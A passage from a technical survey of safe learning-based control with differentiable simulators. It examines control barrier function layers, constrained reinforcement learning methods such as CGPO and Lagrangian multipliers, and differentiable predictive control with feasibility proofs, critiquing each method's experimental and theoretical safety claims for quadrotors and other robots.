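A weaker version may still be true. Li and colleagues note that the slack condition could be relaxed to hold only on average over starting states, but they do not pursue this. They also compared the two gradients during training and found them positively aligned throughout, which is evidence, though not proof, that the method tends to reduce the cost. None of this affects the barrier condition, which restricts the executed control regardless of which gradient trained the policy.

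### Experiments with up to 100 quadcopters

In the experiments, the policy steers groups of agents past two or three obstacles to their targets. The agents are *single integrators* (points whose velocity the policy sets), *double integrators* (points whose acceleration it sets) or quadcopters. Each quadcopter has 12 state variables and four controls, so a group of 100 has 1,200 state variables and 400 controls.

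Li and colleagues compare their method with two alternatives. One uses the same splitting but backpropagates through every iteration ("unrolled" in the table). The other is CVXPYLayers, which is also run in a relaxed form that permits constraint violations but penalizes them heavily. Each entry shows the running cost followed by the terminal cost, and lower is better for both. A dash means training diverged or exceeded the available memory or time.

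| Agents | State, control dimensions | Jacobian-free | Unrolled | CVXPYLayers | CVXPYLayers, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 single integrators | 150, 150 | 82.28, 0.749 | 117.70, 15.0 | 75.87, 0.128 | 76.28, 0.124 |
| 1 double integrator | 4, 2 | 0.14, 0.0049 | 0.36, 1.01 | 0.23, 0.0013 | 0.33, 0.0006 |
| 6 double integrators | 24, 12 | 5.19, 0.013 | 5.92, 0.106 | 5.46, 0.0006 | 5.39, 0.0006 |
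| 5 quadcopters | 60, 20 | 23.14, 0.123 | 23.75, 0.066 | – | 25.40, 0.032 |
| 30 quadcopters | 360, 120 | 172.07, 0.182 | 173.60, 0.888 | – | – |
| 100 quadcopters | 1,200, 400 | 795.33, 1.66 | – | – | – |

The Jacobian-free method was the only one that completed all six tasks. Where CVXPYLayers worked, it brought the agents closer to their targets, and with 50 single integrators it also had the lower running cost. Li and colleagues acknowledge that CVXPYLayers is often sufficient for small problems. The small differences in running cost mean little, because the standard deviation across repeated runs with 30 quadcopters was about 16.

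Much of the difference at scale comes from memory use. With 30 quadcopters, peak graphics memory was 235 megabytes for the Jacobian-free method, 2,240 for CVXPYLayers and 4,028 for the unrolled version. With 100 quadcopters, the other two exceeded the 16-gigabyte limit, while the Jacobian-free method needed about 2 gigabytes. On the single integrators, CVXPYLayers used less graphics memory than the Jacobian-free method (122 megabytes against 565) but more than four times as much main memory. The Jacobian-free method also had the shortest time per epoch in every comparison.

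The tasks are easier than their dimensions suggest because the agents do not interact. Each constraint involves one agent and one obstacle, so the barrier condition does not prevent two quadcopters from colliding with each other. The dynamics and costs do not couple the agents either. The largest quadratic program therefore splits into 100 separate ones, each with four controls and three constraints. A solver that used this structure would avoid most of the cubic-time computation, even with exact derivatives. Constraints between agents would couple these small problems and give a better test of scaling.

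Li and colleagues report that the smallest barrier value stayed above zero along the simulated trajectories of the trained policies. They take this as confirmation that the method is safe by design, but the time step is 0.2 seconds and they prove nothing about the motion between steps. Their simulator uses a fourth-order Runge-Kutta scheme, which is much more accurate than Euler steps but does not guarantee safety between them. If an agent moves 0.2 length units per step past an obstacle of radius 0.35, both sampled positions can lie outside the obstacle while the straight path between them cuts up to 0.015 units into it. The simulations also contain no disturbance, and the quadratic program has no limits on thrust or torque. These results therefore do not establish provable safety as defined so far.

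### When no input is admissible

The quadratic program has a solution only if some input satisfies all constraints at once. For example, suppose a cart between walls at $x=-1$ and $x=1$ is at $x=0$, moving right at 2.8 m/s, and the controller sets its acceleration $a$. For each wall, $h$ is the distance to it, and the functions $\alpha_1(h)=p_1h$ and $\alpha_2(h_1)=p_2h_1$ are linear. With $p_1=p_2=3$ for the right wall, the condition requires $a\le-7.8$. With $p_1=p_2=1$ for the left wall, it requires $a\ge-6.6$. No acceleration satisfies both, although braking at 4 m/s² would stop the cart in time.

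The multipliers cause this conflict, and changing them can resolve it. Raising $p_2$ for the right wall from 3 to 10 relaxes its limit to $-6.4$, so any acceleration between $-6.6$ and $-6.4$ is admissible. Xiao and colleagues introduced *BarrierNet*, a quadratic-program layer in which a neural network learns such multipliers. The original version learned by imitating reference controls. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains the layer by backpropagating a score through it and the known dynamics, and lets the multipliers change along the trajectory.

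They also prove a condition under which the program has a solution. For a second-order barrier, the condition is that $h_1>0$ at all times, because a large enough $p_2$ then outweighs every other term, even with limited inputs. But a solution at one moment does not guarantee one later. Suppose the cart can brake at no more than 5 m/s². Full braking satisfies the right wall's condition at first if $p_2$ is at least 17. After about 0.07 seconds of full braking, $h_1$ falls to zero while still decreasing, and no value of $p_2$ can then satisfy the condition. The cart would still stop after 0.78 metres, short of the wall, but the barrier function with $p_1=3$ is not valid for these brakes.

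Liu and colleagues include $h_1$ in the training score, which encourages it to stay positive, but they acknowledge that this is not guaranteed. In their main test, a robot with four state variables and two inputs had to reach one region within two seconds and another between seconds two and five, while avoiding two obstacles. The score is positive only if the robot meets all requirements, including the input limits. The best scores were about 0.45 with fixed multipliers, 0.6 with changing multipliers and 0.7 when the score also included feasibility. Only the last version kept a positive score throughout training.

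Several trajectories from the version with fixed multipliers went through an obstacle, despite the barrier constraints. A likely cause is that the controller held each input for 0.1 seconds between updates. Liu and colleagues give the same explanation for why an untrained barrier controller failed to reach the second region. After an initial phase, they removed the input limits from the quadratic program and kept them only in the score. The results therefore show that training can produce inputs within the limits, but not whether the program stays solvable when the limits are hard constraints.

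The relaxed program that Li and colleagues tested always has a solution, because it allows a violation when no admissible input satisfies the safety constraint. The large penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out, so a designer who needs a proof of safety must either show that an admissible input satisfying the constraint always exists or keep a verified backup controller.

For many machines, finding a valid $h$ is the harder task. If a machine has limited brakes, for example, the distance to the obstacle alone is not a valid $h$. Where no formula is known, engineers can train a neural network to represent $h$. Kamaldar built a compiler that computes the derivatives of such a network on a microcontroller, using a small working memory that does not grow with the number of layers. The derivatives are exact apart from rounding, so the filter avoids the error of finite differences.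 But the compiler does not prove that the trained network satisfies the barrier inequality at every state, and without that proof the theorem does not apply.

### Barrier functions and reachable sets

A control barrier function $h$ also defines an invariant set, the states with $h\ge0$. In practice, it differs from the safeguards of Walter and colleagues in how the designer finds that set and how the program checks an action.

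Unlike reachability analysis, the basic barrier condition ignores disturbances, but a designer can correct for them by subtracting their worst-case effect. If the scalar system becomes $\dot x=u+w$ with $|w|\le0.1$, the limit on $u$ at $x=0.8$ falls from 0.4 to 0.3. For a general system, the correction is the largest amount by which a disturbance can lower $\dot h$. Neither Li and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues include this correction in their experiments, and the latter name disturbances and model errors as open problems.

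Reachable sets also handle sampled control more easily than barrier functions. A one-step reachability check evaluates the effect of holding an action for the whole step, so a longer step automatically leads to a stricter limit, whereas a barrier controller needs the additional margin described earlier. The reachability check must still enclose the motion within the step to cover continuous time.

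Barrier functions require dynamics that are linear in the input, whereas reachability analysis can also handle dynamics that are nonlinear in the input. The functions $f$ and $G$ can still depend on the state in any smooth nonlinear way, and the condition on the input remains exactly linear. The zonotope safeguards need a convex safe set, but barrier functions do not, so one formula can describe all the space around a pillar.

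The barrier program is also much smaller, because each barrier adds one inequality and no unknowns, whereas the zonotope containment test adds many unknowns. Much of this difference comes from leaving the disturbance and the time step out of the check. Adding worst-case margins for both keeps the program small, but the designer has to derive and prove those margins for each system.

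## Safety as a constraint in the training objective

Safeguards and barrier layers need a proven safe set and computing time at every step. A designer who lacks either can instead add a safety cost to the training objective. The simulator then differentiates this cost through the equations of motion, as it does the reward. The safety of the finished policy depends on how well training went.

The usual framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, an ordinary Markov decision process with a limit $b$ on the expected total of a cost $c$, the weakest kind of safety claim. With $L(\theta)$ as the task cost, such as the negative return, the problem is

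$$\min_\theta L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\theta)\le b,\qquad C(\theta)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A policy that satisfies the constraint is *feasible*.

Suppose that a policy has one parameter $\theta$, the number of metres by which a quadrotor swings wide of a pillar. The loss from the detour is $L=\theta^2$, the safety cost is $C=(1-\theta)^2$ for detours of up to a metre, and $C$ must not exceed 0.25. The best feasible policy has $\theta=0.5$.

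### A fixed penalty

The simplest method adds the safety cost to the task cost with a fixed weight $\lambda$ and follows the gradient of the sum:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\big(\nabla L(\theta)+\lambda\nabla C(\theta)\big).$$

In the example, the sum is smallest at $\theta=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so a weight of 1 gives exactly the half-metre detour. If the penalty for detours quadruples, the same weight gives $\theta=0.2$ and a safety cost of 0.64, far above the limit. The designer would have to find the new weight, 4, by trial and error.

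Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics*, used a fixed penalty to train quadrotors that fly through unknown surroundings with a depth camera. Their simulator, described in the 2024 preprint of this work, *Back to Newton's Laws*, treats the quadrotor as a point mass with air drag and a delayed response to thrust commands. The policy, a recurrent network that keeps a memory between steps, receives a depth image of only 16 × 12 pixels. Each training round simulates 64 flights of ten seconds among random boxes, spheres, cylinders and planes.

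The loss has four terms with fixed weights:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_v+2\,\mathcal L_c+0.01\,\mathcal L_a+0.001\,\mathcal L_j .$$

The term $\mathcal L_v$ compares the average velocity over two seconds with the desired velocity, while $\mathcal L_a$ and $\mathcal L_j$ penalise acceleration and abrupt changes in it. The obstacle term is

$$\mathcal L_c=\frac1T\sum_k v_k\Big[\max(1-d_k,0)^2+2.5\ln\big(1+e^{-32d_k}\big)\Big],$$

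where $d_k$ is the gap between the drone and the nearest obstacle and $v_k$ is the speed of approach. The preprint prints the exponent with a plus sign, which would make the penalty grow with distance and can hardly be what they used. For a drone approaching at 2 m/s, one step contributes 0.5 at a distance of half a metre, 5.5 at the surface and 18.6 at ten centimetres inside the obstacle. A drone that hovers next to a wall pays nothing.

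Plain backpropagation through all 150 steps gave exploding gradients and trained the policy to avoid obstacles that were not yet in its camera's view. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the gradient by $e^{-0.92\,\Delta t}$ at every step backwards in time, with $\Delta t=1/15$ second. An effect one second ahead keeps 40% of its weight, and an effect five seconds ahead keeps 1%. Training without this decay was slower and gave a less successful policy.

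The policy transferred to a real 365-gram drone without further training. It ran on a $21 computer and reached 20 m/s in a forest, twice the speed of earlier policies trained by imitation. It succeeded in 90% of flights in complex environments, compared with 60% for the previous best method. Zhang and colleagues report that training needed only a tenth of PPO's samples. The success rates are imprecise because each simulated condition had ten flights, and nine successes in ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%.

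A fixed penalty does guarantee that if $\theta^*$ minimises $L+\lambda C$, it has the lowest task cost of any policy with a safety cost of at most $C(\theta^*)$, since a policy with a lower task cost and no higher safety cost would have a lower sum. But the designer learns $C(\theta^*)$ only after training, and gradient descent on a neural network may stop at a poor local minimum. The flight policy lacks even this guarantee, because the decayed gradient is not the gradient of the stated loss.

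It needs very little information. A drone entering an unknown forest has no map from which to compute an invariant set, so the proof methods described so far could not be used there. The drawback is that one flight in ten fails.

### An adaptive multiplier

A *Lagrangian* method adjusts the weight during training. It starts from the function $L(\theta)+\lambda\,(C(\theta)-b)$, which training lowers by changing $\theta$ and raises by changing $\lambda$:

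$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\big(\nabla L(\theta)+\lambda\nabla C(\theta)\big),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda\,(C(\theta)-b)\big).$$

The weight, now called the *multiplier*, rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls while the policy satisfies it with a margin. In the pillar example, the multiplier settles at 1, or at 4 if detours are penalized four times as heavily, and the detour is half a metre in both cases. The designer chooses the limit and no longer has to guess the weight.

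If both updates converge, the policy satisfies the constraint, because otherwise the multiplier would still be rising. But convergence is not guaranteed. The multiplier rises only after a violation and stays high for a while after the violation ends, so the policy can alternate between violating and satisfying the constraint.

### Predicting the cost of the next policy

A *trust-region* method tries to avoid these swings by predicting the safety cost of a new policy before adopting it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a method for differentiable simulators, constrained gradient-based policy optimisation (CGPO).

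Sampling-based algorithms of this type predict the change in cost from an old policy $\pi$ to a new one $\pi'$ with the advantage function $A_\pi$, here computed for costs instead of rewards:

$$\frac1{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\pi,\;a\sim\pi}\Big[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,A_\pi(s,a)\Big].$$

The distribution $d_\pi$ describes the states that the old policy visits, which introduces some error because the new policy will visit others. The formula also requires a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 and assumes that the task never ends. This is a larger problem, because most safety benchmarks limit an undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps.

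Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and $\gamma=0.99$. Steps after the episode ends then carry 37% of the total weight in the discounted sum. If a new policy delays a cost of 1 from step 10 to step 90, the true total stays the same but the discounted sum falls by 0.50, so the algorithm acts as if it had gained room under the limit. In a simple test where the cost depended only on the agent's position, Dai and colleagues measured errors larger than the change the formula was meant to predict. The error comes from the infinite horizon rather than from sampling as such, since a version of the formula with a separate advantage function for each time step would be exact for finite episodes if the states came from the new policy.

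CGPO replaces this formula with a straight-line prediction from the analytic gradient. For a parameter change $\delta$,

$$\hat C(\theta+\delta)=C(\theta)+\delta^\top\nabla C(\theta),\qquad \big|\hat C(\theta+\delta)-C(\theta+\delta)\big|\le\tfrac12\,\epsilon\,\lVert\delta\rVert^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ bounds the curvature of $C$ between the two policies. Halving the step therefore cuts the error bound to a quarter. Each update looks for the best step within a radius $\Delta$, the trust region, that keeps the predicted cost within the limit:

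$$\min_\delta\;g^\top\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad e+q^\top\delta\le0,\quad\lVert\delta\rVert\le\Delta,$$

with $g=\nabla L$, $q=\nabla C$ and $e=C(\theta)-b$. The predicted boundary of the feasible region lies at a distance of $|e|/\lVert q\rVert$, and the solution depends on whether the radius reaches it:

- If the policy is infeasible and the boundary is out of reach, the update ignores the task and lowers the cost as fast as possible, $\delta=-\Delta\,q/\lVert q\rVert$.
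- If the policy is feasible and the boundary is out of reach, the update ignores the constraint, $\delta=-\Delta\,g/\lVert g\rVert$.
- If the boundary is within reach, the update takes the same task step wherever the prediction allows it. Otherwise it moves to the boundary and uses the rest of the radius to move along it:

$$\delta=-\frac{e}{\lVert q\rVert^2}\,q-\sqrt{\Delta^2-\frac{e^2}{\lVert q\rVert^2}}\;\frac{g_\perp}{\lVert g_\perp\rVert},$$

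where $g_\perp$ is the part of $g$ perpendicular to $q$.

Whenever this problem has a solution, the new policy satisfies

$$C(\theta+\delta)\le b+\tfrac12\,\epsilon\,\Delta^2 .$$

The method thus bounds the violation after each update but does not rule it out. In the pillar example at $\theta=0.7$, the cost is 0.09 and the task favours a smaller detour. Under the linear approximation, a step of 0.267 raises the cost to the limit of 0.25. The true cost after that step is 0.32, so one update makes a feasible policy infeasible. If the radius limits each step to 0.1, two steps bring the policy to $\theta=0.5$, where the cost is exactly at the limit.

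The curvature $\epsilon$ is unknown for a neural network, so Dai and colleagues adapt the radius by checking each prediction afterwards. One ratio divides the actual change in return by the predicted change. Another divides the distance between the new cost and the limit by the prediction error:

$$\zeta=\frac{|b-C(\theta+\delta)|}{|C(\theta+\delta)-\hat C(\theta+\delta)|}.$$

The radius shrinks if either ratio is too small and grows if both are large enough. As published, the second check misses prediction errors when a step goes exactly to the predicted boundary, because $\hat C$ then equals $b$ and $\zeta$ equals 1 however wrong the prediction was. Both thresholds for $\zeta$ are below 1, so near the limit only the return check can shrink the radius.

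In practice, CGPO computes both gradients over short windows, as SHAC does, with one critic for future rewards and another for future costs. The critics also receive the time step, because the remaining cost of a finite episode depends on how much time is left. The proven bound does not include the critics' errors or the noise from a finite number of flights.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, two with position limits and two with speed limits, using five random seeds. In the table, "Lagrangian SHAC" is SHAC with an adaptive multiplier. CPO and APPO are both sampling-based methods; CPO uses a trust region and APPO uses a Lagrangian. Each entry gives the millions of steps needed to converge to the best feasible policy, followed by the percentage of updates near the limit that violated the constraint. CPO has no violation percentage for the cheetah because it found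 no feasible policy there.

| Robot | CPO | APPO | Lagrangian SHAC | CGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 6.72, 6.0% | 5.95, 6.6% | 2.32, 46.3% | 1.77, 4.0% |
| Reaching arm | 1.98, 30.7% | 4.22, 46.0% | 2.96, 50.6% | 1.15, 14.3% |
| Half-cheetah | 5.81, – | 3.58, 18.3% | 3.15, 65.9% | 2.02, 7.3% |
| Ant | 16.9, 24.6% | 10.8, 9.5% | 16.7, 57.5% | 8.52, 6.4% |

CGPO was best on both measures for every robot. It needed 8% to 42% fewer steps than the fastest of the six competing algorithms on each task. Lagrangian SHAC was often fast but violated the constraint in about half of the updates near the limit, which is consistent with the expected swings. CGPO violated it in 4% to 14% of those updates.

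The predictions were less accurate for the half-cheetah, whose contacts with the ground make the simulator less smooth. On two tasks without a differentiable simulator, Dai and colleagues trained a small network to imitate the dynamics and took the gradient from that network. This worked but took extra computing time.

### A constraint on the closest approach

*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (Tan, Krishnapur and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Lagrangian updates but changes what the constraint measures, because a limit on the total cost suits collisions poorly. The quadrotor must fly between vertical cylinders 1.4 metres across to reach a target. The policy receives the quadrotor's state and the position and size of every cylinder, so it doesn't need vision. Each update backpropagates through 256 simulated flights, each lasting 300 steps, or nine seconds.

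At each step the cost depends on the clearance $s$, the distance from the drone's centre to the surface of the nearest cylinder, which is negative inside it:

$$c(s)=\big[1+\tanh S(-s)\big]\,e^{-4S(s)},\qquad S(x)=\tfrac1{60}\ln\big(1+e^{60x}\big).$$

The function $S$ is a smooth version of $\max(0,x)$. The cost is 0.14 at half a metre from the cylinder's surface, 0.37 at a quarter of a metre and 0.97 at the surface. Inside the cylinder, it keeps rising but never exceeds 2.

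This upper bound steadies the multiplier. Tan and colleagues also tried a cost like the one in Zhang and colleagues' penalty, with the limit set to the same physical clearance of about 26 centimetres. The logarithmic term of that penalty alone is about 0.0006 at this clearance and 8.1 at ten centimetres inside an obstacle. A safe policy could therefore lower the multiplier only by tiny amounts, whereas one bad violation would raise it thousands of times as much. In their experiment, the multiplier kept growing throughout training with this cost but settled with the bounded one.

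The *log-mean-exp* function combines the costs of one flight into a single number:

$$C^i=\frac1{\kappa}\ln\Big(\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}e^{\kappa c_t^i}\Big),\qquad\kappa=20 .$$

The log-mean-exp of the step costs is close to their mean for small $\kappa$ and close to their maximum for large $\kappa$. If one of 300 steps has a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0, the result is about 0.71, while the mean is 0.003. The result is never above the maximum and at most $\ln(T)/\kappa$ below it, which is 0.29 for 300 steps. A second log-mean-exp, with $\kappa=5$, combines the 256 flights into the constraint value $C$, which must not exceed 0.35. Because $C$ covers all steps of all flights, a single multiplier is enough.

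Tan and colleagues tested this choice by comparing how well different aggregates separate flights with collisions from flights without them. For each aggregate, they calculated the probability that a random flight with a collision scores higher than a random flight without one. It was 1.000 for the exact maximum, 0.998 for log-mean-exp and 0.697 for the sum.

### The three methods on the same scenarios

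Tan and colleagues trained all three kinds of method on their task and tested them on 10,240 scenarios in which a cylinder stood between start and target. "Zhang penalty" is the obstacle penalty of Zhang and colleagues, used here to train a policy that receives obstacle information directly, so its results don't measure the performance of the vision-based policy. The fixed-weight results use Tan and colleagues' own cost. Task cost measures velocity tracking and smoothness, and clearance is the distance that 95% of flights exceeded.

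| Method | Task cost | Mean $C^i$ | Collisions | Clearance | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang penalty, analytic gradient | 1.70 | 0.019 | 0.00% | 0.665 m | 100.0% |
| Zhang penalty, PPO | 3.48 | 0.027 | 0.18% | 0.504 m | 90.5% |
| CGPO, limit 5 | 6.40 | 0.129 | 4.12% | 0.042 m | 10.3% |
| CGPO, limit 40 | 0.52 | 1.098 | 92.75% | −0.664 m | 97.7% |
| Fixed weight 4 | 0.34 | 1.122 | 99.23% | −0.662 m | 100.0% |
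| Fixed weight 16 | 6.76 | 0.450 | 8.66% | −0.044 m | 67.9% |
| Fixed weight 32 | 12.05 | 0.504 | 0.29% | 0.081 m | 19.4% |
| Adaptive multiplier | 1.17 | 0.571 | 0.44% | 0.018 m | 100.0% |

The adaptive multiplier combined a low task cost with few collisions. Its task cost was 31% below that of the Zhang penalty, but the Zhang penalty had no collisions and kept much further from the cylinders. The better choice depends on how much a designer values smooth, direct flight over distance from the cylinders.

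CGPO did badly with both limits because a limit on the summed cost is hard to translate into a distance. A drone that always stayed one metre from the nearest cylinder would accumulate a cost of 5.5 over 300 steps, more than the limit of 5. A limit of 40 would allow it to spend more than a second at the surface of a cylinder. Tan and colleagues tried only these two limits, and one in between might have worked better.

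The adaptive multiplier ended at 2.29, yet its policy was far safer than the one trained with a fixed weight of 4. If every run had found the true minimum of its loss, a higher weight could not have given a higher safety cost. With a weight of 4, the loss computed from the test results is $0.34+4\times1.122=4.8$ for the policy trained with that weight and 3.5 for the adaptive policy. The adaptive policy also has a lower loss than the policies trained with weights of 16 and 32 when the loss is computed with those weights. The fixed-weight runs had therefore probably stopped at poor local minima. The adaptive multiplier started at 8 and changed during training. This variation may have helped the adaptive run avoid such minima, and if so, it mattered more than finding the right weight.

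In a harder test, Tan and colleagues doubled the number of cylinders to eight and allowed gaps as narrow as half a metre, compared with 1.4 metres in training. The adaptive policy reached the target in 99.0% of 2,112 scenarios, compared with 58.3% for the policy trained with the Zhang penalty. The Zhang policy probably did worse because it had learned to keep about 0.67 metres from every cylinder, which is impossible in a narrow gap.

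A flight counted as a success if it reached the target, even if it hit a cylinder on the way. The policy with a fixed weight of 4 reached the target in every scenario but flew through a cylinder in 99% of them. In the dense scenes, at least 5% of the adaptive policy's flights went 19 centimetres or more into a cylinder, and at least 5% of the flights with the Zhang penalty went 38 centimetres or more. Both policies would have crashed in many of these scenes.

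### Why the test result lies above the limit

Training limited $C$ to 0.35, but the adaptive policy averaged 0.571 in the test. Tan and colleagues do not explain the difference. The two numbers are computed differently, but this cannot explain the gap. The limit applies to the log-mean-exp over a whole batch of flights, while 0.571 is the plain average of the values for single flights. A log-mean-exp is never smaller than the plain average, so the test result would be 0.571 or higher if it were computed like the training constraint.

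The scenarios are the more likely cause. During training, many random pairs of start and target had no cylinder between them, and these easy flights lowered the aggregate. The test included only obstructed pairs, and it lasted 600 steps instead of 300, which gave slow flights more time to reach a cylinder. The multiplier settled at a positive value, which suggests that the policy met the limit on the training scenarios.

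A cost of 0.35 corresponds to a clearance of 26 centimetres, whereas a 600-step flight with an aggregate of 0.571 comes within about 3 to 14 centimetres of a cylinder. These distances are measured from the drone's centre, so a real drone's frame or rotors would touch the cylinder in many flights that count as free of collisions. A designer has to enlarge the cylinders by at least the drone's radius before giving them to the policy.

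### From simulation to a real drone

Tan and colleagues ran the policy in Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, with a real drone's flight software and no further training. Over 100 flights, the velocity-tracking cost rose by 13%, from 0.068 to 0.077. Safety worsened more, with the mean aggregate rising from 0.669 to 0.863. The deepest intrusion into a cylinder averaged 19 millimetres, up from 0.1 millimetres, and reached 97 millimetres in the worst case.

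They repeated a tenth of these cases on a physical quadrotor tracked by motion capture and saw no intrusions, but ten flights are weak evidence of safety. On a separate course around four cylinders, the drone reached all twelve waypoints but entered a cylinder by up to eight centimetres on one leg. It did not crash because the cylinders existed only in the policy's input, and the physical obstacles were stand-ins for them.

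### What the convergence theorem leaves open

Tan and colleagues prove that their updates are *asymptotically feasible*. For every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ and every point in training, there is a later update $k$ with

$$C(\theta_k)\le b+\varepsilon .$$

The main assumptions are that the parameters stay in a bounded set, that the step sizes shrink in a prescribed way, with $\eta_\lambda$ shrinking faster than $\eta_\theta$, and that the gradient of $C$ never vanishes at or near an infeasible policy. The proof first shows that the multiplier stays below some bound $\Lambda$, because a large multiplier makes every update reduce the safety cost. Adding up the multiplier updates from step $n$ to step $N$ then gives

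$$\sum_{k=n}^{N-1}\eta_{\lambda,k}\,\big(C(\theta_k)-b\big)\le\Lambda .$$

If $C$ stayed above $b+\varepsilon$ forever, the left side would grow without bound, since the step sizes sum to infinity. The cost must therefore return to the limit repeatedly.

This result is much weaker than a proof that the drone never hits an obstacle. A run whose cost alternated between 0.1 and 0.6 forever would satisfy the theorem, although half of its policies would be infeasible. The theorem does not identify which policy to keep, and it gives no guarantee about the task cost. The published experiment also falls outside the theorem's assumptions, because both step sizes were constant and $\eta_\lambda$ was 100 times as large as $\eta_\theta$. Nobody can check the assumption about the gradient for a neural network.

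None of the three methods makes a policy provably safe. Even a policy that meets the limit exactly can collide. Suppose that 5 of the 256 flights in a batch each have an aggregate of 1, which is possible only if the drone enters a cylinder, and that the other 251 have 0.2. The batch aggregate is then 0.34, which is within the limit. The constraint also covers only starting points and obstacles like those in training, and the simulator contains no gusts.

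Tan and colleagues reply that a violation during training does no harm in a simulator, so only the final policy matters. This is a good answer to the objection that training passes through infeasible policies, but it doesn't show that the final policy is safe. They propose enlarging the obstacles by a margin. Ten centimetres would have covered every intrusion in the 100 Gazebo flights, and a new flight from the same distribution has about a 1% chance of intruding further than the largest of those. The margin would also narrow every gap by 20 centimetres, leaving only 30 centimetres in the tightest of the dense scenes.

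A designer who needs a proof of safety can still add a run-time filter if a model and a safe set are available, as they might be for the quadrotor among known cylinders. Training with a safety cost can then help keep the filter's corrections rare.

Safety violations during training can cause harm when the policy trains on the physical machine. In *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2026) alternated between physical flight and a differentiable simulation, and raised a drone's top speed from 2.0 to 7.3 m/s in about 100 seconds of flying. Because the drone could crash during these flights, they used a barrier function to enforce safety while the policy was still learning.

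## Proving a trained policy safe without a filter at run time

A designer can try to prove that the trained network keeps the system safe on its own, without a run-time filter. The machine then only has to evaluate the network in operation. The proof has to cover just that one policy, but it depends on details of the network that don't matter when proving a safeguard safe.

Bastani noted that a failed proof does not show how to repair the policy. Newer methods address this by training on quantities that the proof uses.

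### Differentiable predictive control

*Model predictive control* (MPC) plans the next $N$ steps by solving an optimisation problem, executes the first action and plans again from the new state. *Differentiable predictive control* (DPC) moves this optimisation into training. A program samples $m$ starting states, simulates the policy for $N$ steps from each, and backpropagates the average cost through the dynamics:

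$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac1{mN}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\Big[\alpha_\ell\,\ell(x_k^i,u_k^i)+\alpha_h\,p_x\big(h(x_k^i)\big)+\alpha_g\,p_u\big(g(u_k^i)\big)+\alpha_N\,p_N(x_N^i)\Big].$$

The term $\ell$ measures performance, for example by the squared distance from a target. The functions $p_x$ and $p_u$ penalise violations of the state constraint $h(x)\ge0$ and the input constraint $g(u)\ge0$, and $p_N$ penalises a bad final state. The gradient of this loss is an analytic policy gradient with fixed penalty weights and no critic.

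Wu and Drgoňa (2026), in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control*, add a second training stage and a theorem that is meant to prove the trained policy safe. The stage uses a discrete-time version of the barrier condition. Let $F(x,u)$ be the next state and define the *margin*

$$r(x)=h\big(F(x,\pi_\theta(x))\big)-(1-\eta)\,h(x),\qquad 0<\eta\le1 .$$

If $h(x)\ge0$ and the margin $r(x)\ge0$, the next state also satisfies $h\ge0$. The second stage adds three terms to the loss. The first keeps trajectories close to those from the first stage. The second is a logarithmic barrier, $-\tau\log r$, which rises steeply as the margin approaches zero. The logarithm is undefined for negative margins, so the program adds a slack variable to $r$, and the third term penalises the square of that variable. Training can stop once every slack is zero, because the margin is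 then positive at every training state. A bounded output layer enforces the input limits.

### From finitely many samples to every state

The argument extends this positive margin from the training states to all states in five steps:

1. The dynamics, the constraint function and the policy are *Lipschitz continuous*, meaning that their steepness has an upper bound. The margin then has one too, with the constant
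$$L=L_h\,(L_{F,x}+L_{F,u}L_\pi)+(1-\eta)L_h .$$
2. From every safe starting state, some sequence of controls satisfies the barrier condition.
3. The safe states that the system can reach at each time step form a *compact* set, one that is closed and bounded.
4. If a training state $x^*$ has a positive margin, every state within a distance of $r(x^*)/L$ has a margin of at least zero, so each training state certifies a ball around itself.
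5. By the Heine-Borel theorem, whenever open balls cover a compact set, finitely many of them already cover it. Finitely many training samples are therefore enough.

The fifth step assumes what it should prove. It needs a ball around every reachable safe state, but a state has a ball only if the trained policy already has a positive margin there, and training achieves this only at the samples. Adding samples also changes the network, which can shrink the balls around earlier samples. The proof of the related theorem, that violations never become more likely as samples are added, has the same gap because it assumes those balls are fixed. Wu and Drgoňa describe their main result as an existence result.

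Their final proposition is more useful because it makes the cover an explicit condition. The policy is safe if the balls around the training states cover the reachable safe states. To build a complete proof on this, a designer could choose a minimum margin $\beta$ and a maximum steepness $L_{\max}$ before training, place samples so that every state lies within $\beta/L_{\max}$ of one, and then train until the margins and the steepness meet these limits. Meeting them would establish the cover, though training might never do so.

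The second step assumes that safe controls exist, which is a stronger assumption than it looks. When the vehicle in the earlier braking example can no longer stop in time, it still satisfies the distance constraint, but the margin will be negative at some later state before the crash, and no ball can cover that state. The assumption therefore requires $h$ to describe an invariant set already. Finding such an $h$ is hard, and a safeguard needs one too.

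The proposition also includes safety at all later times, although its cover extends only over the training horizon. This would hold if the constraints and the policy did not change with time and the balls covered the whole set $h\ge0$, since this set would then be invariant. The model also omits bounded disturbances. A disturbance that moves the next state by up to $\bar w$ can lower $h$ by up to $L_h\bar w$, so the certified radius would have to shrink to $(r-L_h\bar w)/L$.

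### How many samples a cover needs

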